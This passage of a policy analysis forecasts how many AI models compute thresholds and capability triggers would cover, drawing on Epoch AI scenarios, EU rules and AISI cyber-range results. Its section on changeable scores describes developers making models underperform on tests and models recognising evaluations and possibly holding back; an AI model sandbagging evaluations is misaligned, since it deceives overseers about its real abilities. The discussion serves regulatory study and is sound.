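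In 2024 many companies trained models of similar size, and none used more compute than Google's largest training run of 2023. Then xAI trained Grok-3 with about nine times as much compute as any earlier model on the list, and the share, s, jumped from 12% to 56%. These shares are too high because the list leaves out models below the threshold and lacks compute estimates for some of the models it includes, which is partly why the formula's counts are too low. But a forecaster who assumed in 2023 that s would stay at 49% would have expected about three models in 2024, and there were 17.

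### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run instead of the total budget. It calculates the size of that run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. For the start of 2025, it assumes a $3 billion cluster. At about $36,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, the middle of Epoch AI's range, that buys 83,000 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second in practice for 100 days, the run uses 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not far from the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok-3.

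The other three inputs are the number of notable models a year, the number of those that used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the spread of model sizes since 2010. They determine how many models there are and how they compare with the largest. A notable model is one that was state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs to create a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario.

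| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models a year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly extends past trends, with the compute used in the largest training run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, then stop expanding because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many companies train models using nearly as much compute as the largest.

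The aggressive scenario is the least plausible. Epoch AI calculated that training all the models in this scenario would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while forecasts of AI's total power demand that year centre on roughly 100 gigawatts. Epoch had already halved the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion for this reason. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, which is feasible if half of AI's power goes to training.

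The median scenario assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, which is also open to some doubt. The number with a known compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes most of the fall to delays in its data, since a small model may need years to collect enough citations to count as notable. A straight line that adds three or four models a year fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, and Epoch AI used that line for the conservative scenario. Exponential growth fits better when the data starts in 2000.

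To test the method, Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions for the four highest thresholds were off by 5 models on average, compared with 8.5 for predictions from data up to 2019. An error of 5 is small for a threshold that 50 models exceed but large for one that 6 exceed. The test used a simpler version of the method, which extended the trend in training compute directly without estimating investment, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the investment forecasts are.

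The two groups' forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold broadly agree. Epoch AI's median is about 80 models by 2028 and 235 by 2030, which implies roughly 140 at the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median for that date is 81, and the top of their range is 148. Both groups relied on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Both forecasts could also be too low for a regulator's purposes, because a law with a compute threshold covers every model above it, not just notable ones. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. On Epoch AI's median inputs, the largest training run by 2030 will use more than a thousand times as much compute as a model just above 10^26 FLOP, so few people may document the smaller model. If the database then misses three in four models,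 as it does at 10^23, the forecast of 235 models would correspond to more than 900.

### Counting only models near the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a relative threshold would cover. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest training run so far, they expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no strong upward trend.

The yearly count is stable because M/T is always 10, so the count is ln 10 divided by s, or about 2.3/s, regardless of the size of the largest run. With s at 0.2, the count is between 11 and 12 models every year. A count of 14 to 16 corresponds to an s of about 0.14 to 0.16.

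Epoch AI used lower figures for the same group of models. It found a historical median of 3 a year and expected 11 in 2030. These figures are lower because few companies could afford a run near the maximum for most of the period since 2010. Recent counts are closer to Kumar and Manning's figure. In 2024 a tenth of the largest run was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and all 17 of that year's models on the list exceeded it. Grok-3 then raised that level to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Five models from the first half of 2025 had estimates above it, and another five had no numerical estimate.

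A relative threshold can also move abruptly, as it did with Grok-3. A new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been well above the threshold in January 2025 but well below it in March. The number of models covered each year may be stable, but a company with a mid-sized model could not have predicted whether its model would be covered.

A relative threshold also requires someone to know the size of the largest run. Suppose that run is ten times the size of the largest one the regulator knows about. A threshold intended to be a tenth of the largest run would then be only a hundredth of it, and the formula would give twice as many models (2 × 2.3/s).

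### The largest known run has barely grown

Epoch AI's median forecast was that 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is close, and only a few models, such as Grok-3 and Grok 4, seem to have public estimates above that level. If that count is accurate, the forecast was several times too high. But developers now disclose so little that the count may be low only because outsiders can't tell which models exceed the threshold.

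The supply of computing power has grown roughly as expected. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The largest known training run has recently grown much more slowly than 4.6 times a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3 had used 19 months earlier. At 4.6 times a year, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The same page gives a growth rate of roughly five times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed models after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore mostly describes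 the period before that.

Part of the slowdown is probably real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. OpenAI broke the trend after GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many people.

But developers have probably also done larger runs without publishing their size. One estimate in a LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, uses the memory of the chips that Anthropic's Mythos probably runs on to infer that the model has perhaps 800 billion active parameters, the ones used for each token. If that is right, 21 trillion tokens of training data would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is only about a third more data than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The model's size is undisclosed,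 so this is a guess, but it suggests that a large developer could now easily exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Another way to test the forecast is to estimate the 2026 training budget and apply the formula:

1. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Suppose they averaged twice that, about 12 million, during 2026.
2. At 30% of their top speed, those chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^29 operations in a year.
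3. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. In 2024, about a tenth of its research and development spending on compute went to the final training runs of released models. Applying both shares to all five developers leaves 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP for such runs.

If the largest run of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, s was about 0.18 and the formula gives 13 new models above 10^26 FLOP. It gives 18 if that run was no larger than Grok 4's, and 6 if it used 3 × 10^27 FLOP. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the total rises from 10 to 30 during the year, which implies about 20 new models. On this rough calculation, the forecast was somewhat too high, but by less than a factor of ten.

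The one-tenth share is the weakest part of the calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, but three companies are a small sample. These are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher, which would raise all three counts. Kumar and Manning's second step depends on the same one-tenth share.

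### If growth slows

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can keep quadrupling their compute every year only by taking a growing share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20% of the supply, at these rates they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the supply, unless spending on chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, accelerates. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, forecasts that the leading model of 2031 will use only 11 times as much pre-training compute as that of 2028, growing about 2.2-fold a year.

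A slowdown would reduce the counts only modestly. If the largest run in the earlier four-year example tripled every year instead of quadrupling, it would be less than half as large by year 4. But the total number of models above 10^25 would fall only from 120 to 111, and the number above 10^26 from 74 to 65, because the formula depends on the logarithm of M. Growth matters much more for thresholds that no model has yet reached. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the first model above 10^28 appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on investment.

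The forecast would be further off if training budgets kept growing but the largest run did not. If the training budget quadruples but companies spend it on more models of the existing maximum size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run's share of the budget falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP then rises from 20 to 78. GPT-5 might therefore have been a sign that more models would cross the threshold rather than fewer, but only if the saved compute went into training other models for release. Much of it may have gone to experiments or to serving OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

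### Reinforcement learning, distillation and unreleased models

Both forecasts assume that one large training run produces one model, but reinforcement learning makes this less true. After pre-training, developers let a model attempt many tasks and reward it for good results. This stage now uses much more compute than it used to. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds three rounds of reinforcement learning at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and launches a new version after every round. The third version exceeds 10^26 FLOP in total, although no single run does. Users would see three new models, but Epoch AI and the European Commission would each count one because all three share a pre-training run.

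Chips also perform fewer operations per second in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. If a company splits its chip time evenly between the two, and its chips reach 30% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, it performs a third fewer operations than it would with pre-training alone. A forecast that converts investment into FLOP at the pre-training rate would then be too high.

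In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can keep capable models below a threshold. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

Epoch AI cites estimates that more efficient methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 every year. At a factor of three, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. This would make a forecast of the count wrong only if developers responded by training smaller models. They may instead invest more, because each unit of compute achieves more. Epoch AI left the effect out of its forecast because the evidence does not settle whether it would raise or lower the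 count. Even if the forecast were correct, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would become a worse measure each year of how many have the abilities that the threshold was meant to capture.

Some models are missing from public counts because their developers do not release them. Denain and Wu list such models among the things that research budgets pay for. Kumar and Manning forecast only released models, and Epoch AI forecasts only publicly known ones. Both forecasts are therefore too low for a law that applies from the start of training or to use inside the company, as the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have done. The size of the shortfall is unknown, because companies have little reason to publish the training compute of unreleased models.

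### From models to developers

Neither forecast includes the number of companies, which Epoch AI lists as a subject for future work. In mid-2025, 12 developers had trained the 33 known models above 10^25 FLOP, an average of 2.75 each. Kumar and Manning's 165 models would come from 60 developers if that ratio holds, or from 12 if the same companies train them all, at about 14 models each.

The cost of a training run suggests that the number of developers will grow. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's current threshold, costs about $25 million under Denain and Wu's method, using the middle of their ranges for chip speed and rental price. Epoch AI expects the computing power that a dollar buys to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would lower the cost to around $12 million by the end of 2028. Rental prices do not always follow that trend, and they rose by about 30% in early 2026 because chips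 were scarce. Even at $25 million, a well-funded start-up could pay for a run that crosses the threshold.

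## Capability triggers: predicting how many models will meet a test of what they can do

As training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. A capability trigger avoids this by applying legal duties to a model based on what it can do, as shown by evaluations or by a regulator's judgement. No regulator seems to have published an estimate of how many models such a trigger would cover.

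### High-impact capabilities and designation

The EU's AI Act already contains a capability trigger. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and other technical tools. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

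The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a better model, and the act does not specify how close a model must come to count as a match. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are not enough, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the act defines it. If courts agree, some models could pass the capability test and still fall outside the category.

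The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. Only one concerns compute. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the decision rests on "an overall assessment", so no fixed formula determines the outcome.

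Forecasting designations means predicting officials' decisions, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any designations from which to extrapolate. A mistaken designation would also stay in the count for some time, because a provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, according to *EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk might include ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it still meets many of the act's criteria for systemic risk, partly because the act's preamble mentions lower barriers to developing biological weapons. The argument is weakest on whether a protein model is "general-purpose". The Commission's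 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion, while the act is ambiguous about biology. If the Commission accepted the argument, a forecast that had counted only chatbot developers would miss developers of biological models, much as the REACH forecasters seem to have missed importers outside the chemical industry.

AI companies use capability triggers in their own safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Deciding what counts as "many" or "well-protected" takes considerable judgement.

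OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, when it could not rule out the Critical level after early tests. This standard requires less evidence than proving that a model has reached that level, and the less a company has tested a model, the less it can rule out. A count of models that might be dangerous could therefore be much higher than a count of models that have passed a test, even under the same definition.

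### What a forecast would need

To predict how many models a capability trigger will cover, a forecaster needs an agreed test, a pass mark, someone to run the test, and an estimate of when each developer will reach the mark.

The most developed proposal for a test in the EU comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission. They combine a model's scores on general benchmarks, such as graduate-level science questions and programming problems, into a single number. They weight the benchmarks using principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. The regulator then chooses a reference model, whose score becomes the pass mark.

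The choice of reference model is a policy decision that largely determines the count. If the regulator picks a year-old model, the rule covers every developer that has since caught up with it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months, so a two-year forecast would have to allow for four revisions. A general test of this kind would still miss ESM3, which cannot answer science questions or write programs.

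The pass mark in a capability test can change how many models a rule covers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks that a model must carry through from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On challenges that Irregular rates as hard, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. A rule would cover both models if it required one success on a hard challenge, only Astra if it required an average of 50% on the full attacks, and neither if it required an elite solution.

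The rule must specify the conditions of the test. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model would pass a test that requires only one success, but not one that requires success in most attempts. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each run, and a model may get further with a higher limit.

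To predict how many developers will have passed a capability test, it is more important to get the date of the first pass right than the other developers' lags, at least soon after that first pass. Suppose eight developers, including the leader, are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 14 months behind the leader, who passes in April. By December, six have passed. A forecaster who thought the lags were one and a half times as long would have predicted five. A forecaster who had the lags right but expected the first pass in October would have predicted three, half the true number.

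### How many AI systems are high-risk?

The AI Act's high-risk category offers the closest evidence on such predictions. It depends on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, rather than its capability, but officials and companies still have to judge whether each system qualifies.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. It explained that the category was meant for exceptional circumstances, but acknowledged that legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. The Commission multiplied this range by its maximum estimate of compliance costs for all AI, about €3 billion in 2025, to estimate that compliance for high-risk applications would cost €100 million to €500 million.

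The supporting study had assumed that high-risk systems made up 10% of AI investment, a different unit. It added that "the actual proportion is unknown", in a passage quoted by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament. Ben Mueller, an analyst whose higher cost estimate the Commission disputed, said the whole debate depended on this fraction (ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021)).

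Two German studies have since classified real examples.

| Source | What it classified | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | All AI applications (an assumption) | 5–15% | – |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 AI systems for company departments | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | 628 German AI start-ups, each by its riskiest use | 25% of the 559 it could classify | 11% |

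Both shares are above the Commission's range, but neither study shows that the Commission was wrong.

The first, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), took its systems from a public library of examples, with 8 to 14 for each department. Human resources supplied 10 of the 106 systems and 9 of the 19 high-risk ones. Without that department, the high-risk share falls to 10%, in the middle of the Commission's range. The examples were not chosen to reflect how many systems of each type are on the market. The sample also left out many specialised products, such as medical devices, and including them would probably have raised the high-risk share.

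The researchers classified 18% of the systems as high-risk, but the share would be 58% if all the unclear cases turned out to be high-risk too. A larger sample would not have narrowed this range, because the researchers had a description of every system and the draft laws but were still unsure what some terms meant, such as "safety component", and "task" in rules on allocating work. They expected companies in doubt to treat their systems as high-risk, but their discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower-risk class.

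The second study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI that the start-ups described publicly. It concludes that the Commission's figure of 5% to 15% of applications "does not apply to German AI startups". But the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its uses was, so its result is not directly comparable with the Commission's.

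The start-ups had about 3.9 uses each on average. If each use had the same chance p of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of start-ups with at least one high-risk use would be:

Share of start-ups = 1 − (1 − p)^3.9

If each use independently had a 5% chance of being high-risk, 18% of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use, and if the chance were 15%, 47% would. The observed 25% corresponds to a chance of about 7%, well within the Commission's range. But a start-up's uses are probably not independent, since a company that sells recruitment software may have several high-risk products. If every start-up's uses were either all high-risk or all not, about 25% of uses could be high-risk. The true share is probably between 7% and 25%, and the institute could narrow that range by publishing the results for each use.

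The start-ups are also all German, and the institute did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would remove some systems from the high-risk category. Its reviewers had no official guidance, and the Commission was still consulting on its guidelines in June 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, so no one will be able to calculate an error ratio for some time.

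### From a small network to the hardest one

High-risk systems number in the thousands, whereas a trigger for dangerous capabilities might at first cover one or two models. The hard part is then predicting how soon other models will meet it. Some of the best evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models try to attack.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish.

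AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

AISI's Zero Energy cyber test took five months to build, and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had designed the test and measured earlier models for years, so an official writing an impact assessment would be unlikely to have predicted this more accurately. If the law had used Zero Energy as its test, the regulator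 would have needed a harder one almost immediately to tell the leading models apart.

At least two models, both from one developer, had passed by December. Untested models may be just as capable, but AISI has so far published results on this range only for OpenAI's models and expects to test others later.

A pass also does not prove that a model could break into any real company. The simulated network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A law would have to state whether it covers what a model can do with its safeguards on or off. Despite these limitations, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

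Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are fairly close behind the leading models. The best one tested in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It performed about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on the cyber ranges it was comparable to a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

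If a lag of four to seven months applied to The Last Ones, an open-weight model would have become able to finish it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat as quickly. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

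### Scores that developers and models can change

Developers can lower a model's score before anyone tests it. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

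Moonshot's decision would have taken the model out of scope with a pass mark of 85%, but would have made no difference with a pass mark of 80%. Such a decision is not improper, since a rule on dangerous capabilities should encourage developers to remove them. But r, the response of firms, can therefore change the count even if the forecaster knows exactly how capable the models would otherwise have been.

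The removal may not last, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Somebody else could train the removed material back in, probably with a small fraction of the original compute. The Commission's usual limit for modified models is far higher, at a third of the original compute, so probably nobody would report the change.

A developer could also leave the ability in place but make the model underperform on the test, for example by giving it poor instructions or too little time. Unlike Moonshot's change, this would reduce the number of covered models without making any model safer. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against it in their proposal.

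Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, so this figure does not show that any model's cyber score is wrong. But a model that knows it is being tested and scores badly may lack the ability or may be holding back.

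A high score is less ambiguous than a low one. A model that breaks into an unfamiliar network during a test has shown that it can do so, although a model can do well on a written benchmark if the answers were in its training data. On practical tests, models recognizing that they are being tested would therefore mostly make the count of dangerous models too low.

### Measuring the danger or knowing the count

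The argument for capability triggers is that they test directly for dangerous abilities. A compute threshold treats all models above it alike, whether or not they can attack a network, and may exempt a distilled model that can. On this view, accurately predicting how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP is of limited use if those are not the dangerous ones.

One objection is that dangerous abilities tend to arrive together with general ability. According to The Decoder, AISI sees cyber skills as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a simple measure such as compute would identify many of the same models before training is finished. The Kimi case suggests that the link is strong but not complete. Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

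The argument against capability triggers is that nobody can know their scope in advance. A regulator cannot decide how many evaluators to hire, and a developer may learn that it is covered only after paying for the training run. Developers can reduce their own uncertainty by using smaller models to predict a larger model's test results. The Commission already asks for such forecasts from providers arguing that a model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. Regulators could collect them from every large developer, but a developer that hopes to stay out of scope has a reason to predict low scores.

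Defenders of these triggers can also point out that few companies have models close to the most advanced ones. In mid-2025, 12 developers were known to be above 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator expected a trigger to cover one of them and it covered all 12, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 12, but the rule would cover only 11 more companies than expected. The SEC's forecast for conflict minerals was wrong by a much smaller factor but by 4,673 companies.

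Few models will meet a capability test only while the dangerous ability is limited to the leading developers. If the threshold is fixed, other developers will reach it within months, followed by anyone who modifies an open-weight model. The regulator could keep the number stable by raising the threshold as the technology advances, but a model that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous when ten others can do the same. The AI Act's definition changes with the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting it without becoming any safer.

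## Designing AI rules that still work when the count is wrong

A regulator that cannot predict how many developers a rule will cover can still limit the damage from a wrong guess. It can make the threshold easy to change, apply the rule to companies instead of models, or delay the expensive duties until developers have registered. California and New York have written some of these designs into laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and a bill in Congress would go further.

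| Rule | Basic duties | Heavier duties | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, in either direction |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
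| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Developers above 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

### Thresholds that officials can change

Giving officials the power to update a threshold lets them correct it without a new law, which matters most when the technology improves as quickly as computers did under the export controls. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add other benchmarks by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

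The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary at the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by ordinary rulemaking, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The under secretary could therefore narrow the rule if it turned out to cover too many developers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold itself.

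California twice considered giving officials such a power but did not enact it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a board to update the law's scope by regulation. Early versions of its successor, SB 53, gave a similar power to the attorney general. Lawmakers removed it to answer the bill's opponents, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. The department may recommend tests based on capabilities as well as new numbers.

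The case for update powers is that every threshold goes out of date. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues in a set of comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that lawmakers should therefore make definitions quick and easy to revise. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) went further in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advising governments to make sure they could replace the metric as well as the threshold number.

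The argument against a power to lower the threshold is that it reduces legal certainty. A company commits money to a training run months before it starts, and a lower threshold could bring that run into scope after the company has bought the chips. American agencies also face a risk in court. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses both as constraints on regulators who define the term. An explicit statutory power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, should be safer than one that an agency infers.

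Officials may also leave the power unused. The Commission was still reviewing its threshold in 2026, more than two years after it agreed on the number.

Lawmakers could avoid that problem by writing the increases into the law, which would also let companies know the threshold years ahead. But the schedule would itself be a forecast. Suppose a law had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 and raised it 4.6-fold a year, the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario. By January 2027 the threshold would be about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly four times the largest training run with a public estimate, and the law would cover no publicly known model.

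### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A relative threshold moves with actual training runs, so nobody has to forecast their growth. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little upward trend, so a regulator could plan its hiring around that number. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who criticizes compute thresholds in general, argued in 2024 that governments using them should at least prefer dynamic ones to fixed ones.

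Its main practical drawback is that a developer's legal status depends on what its competitors do. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing a threshold every January and applying it to all runs that start that year. In January 2025 it would have announced 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run then known. A company starting a run in March would have known where it stood, even though Grok-3 had raised the record in February. But the threshold would have been about a ninetieth of the largest run for the rest of the year instead of a tenth. That roughly doubles the number of models covered, by the earlier formula for the yearly count.

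The other objection is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become harmless when another company trains a larger one. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, today's largest model drops below a tenth of the record after about 20 months. A fixed floor, such as 10^26 FLOP, would keep such models in scope whatever the record is, but the count would then start growing again.

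Relative thresholds therefore suit some duties better than others. Testing for abilities that no model has shown before makes the most sense for the models nearest the record. Protecting a model's weights from theft matters for as long as the weights are dangerous, but a relative threshold would end that duty too early.

### Compute as a first filter

Both kinds of threshold are based on the assumption that training compute is a useful indicator of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, gave a limited defence of that assumption in 2024. They proposed that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use evaluations to decide what each developer has to do.

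*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons for using compute this way. Compute tracks capability closely for a given type of model, is fairly easy to measure and verify, and can be estimated by a developer before training starts. Small developers are also exempted automatically, because large training runs are too expensive for them.

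Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, uses OpenAI's o1 as its main example. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and had trained it to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks the longer it was allowed to think, but training compute does not measure that thinking time. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025) also saw growing evidence that the era of ever larger pre-training runs was ending, which weakens rules that rely on that growth.

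Measuring the compute is also getting harder. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved checkpoint, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. If models start learning continuously during use, a model could cross a threshold months after its release.

Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. The largest publicly known training run has barely grown since Grok-3's release in February 2025, while models have improved greatly, so compute has recently been a poor guide to which model is stronger. But the first models to finish AISI's hardest cyber tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both already had models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Compute seems to be a better guide to which developers are important than to which of their models are stronger, though it would still miss a specialised biological model such as ESM3.

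Legislators have mostly settled on training compute as the first filter. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors all start from a threshold of 10^26 operations and add a financial test for the heavier duties. New York's law also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, so a model can cross its threshold even if no single stage of training does.

### Spending and revenue tests

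Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test and regulate companies. Their illustrative trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that "five to ten" companies are at the frontier in the United States.

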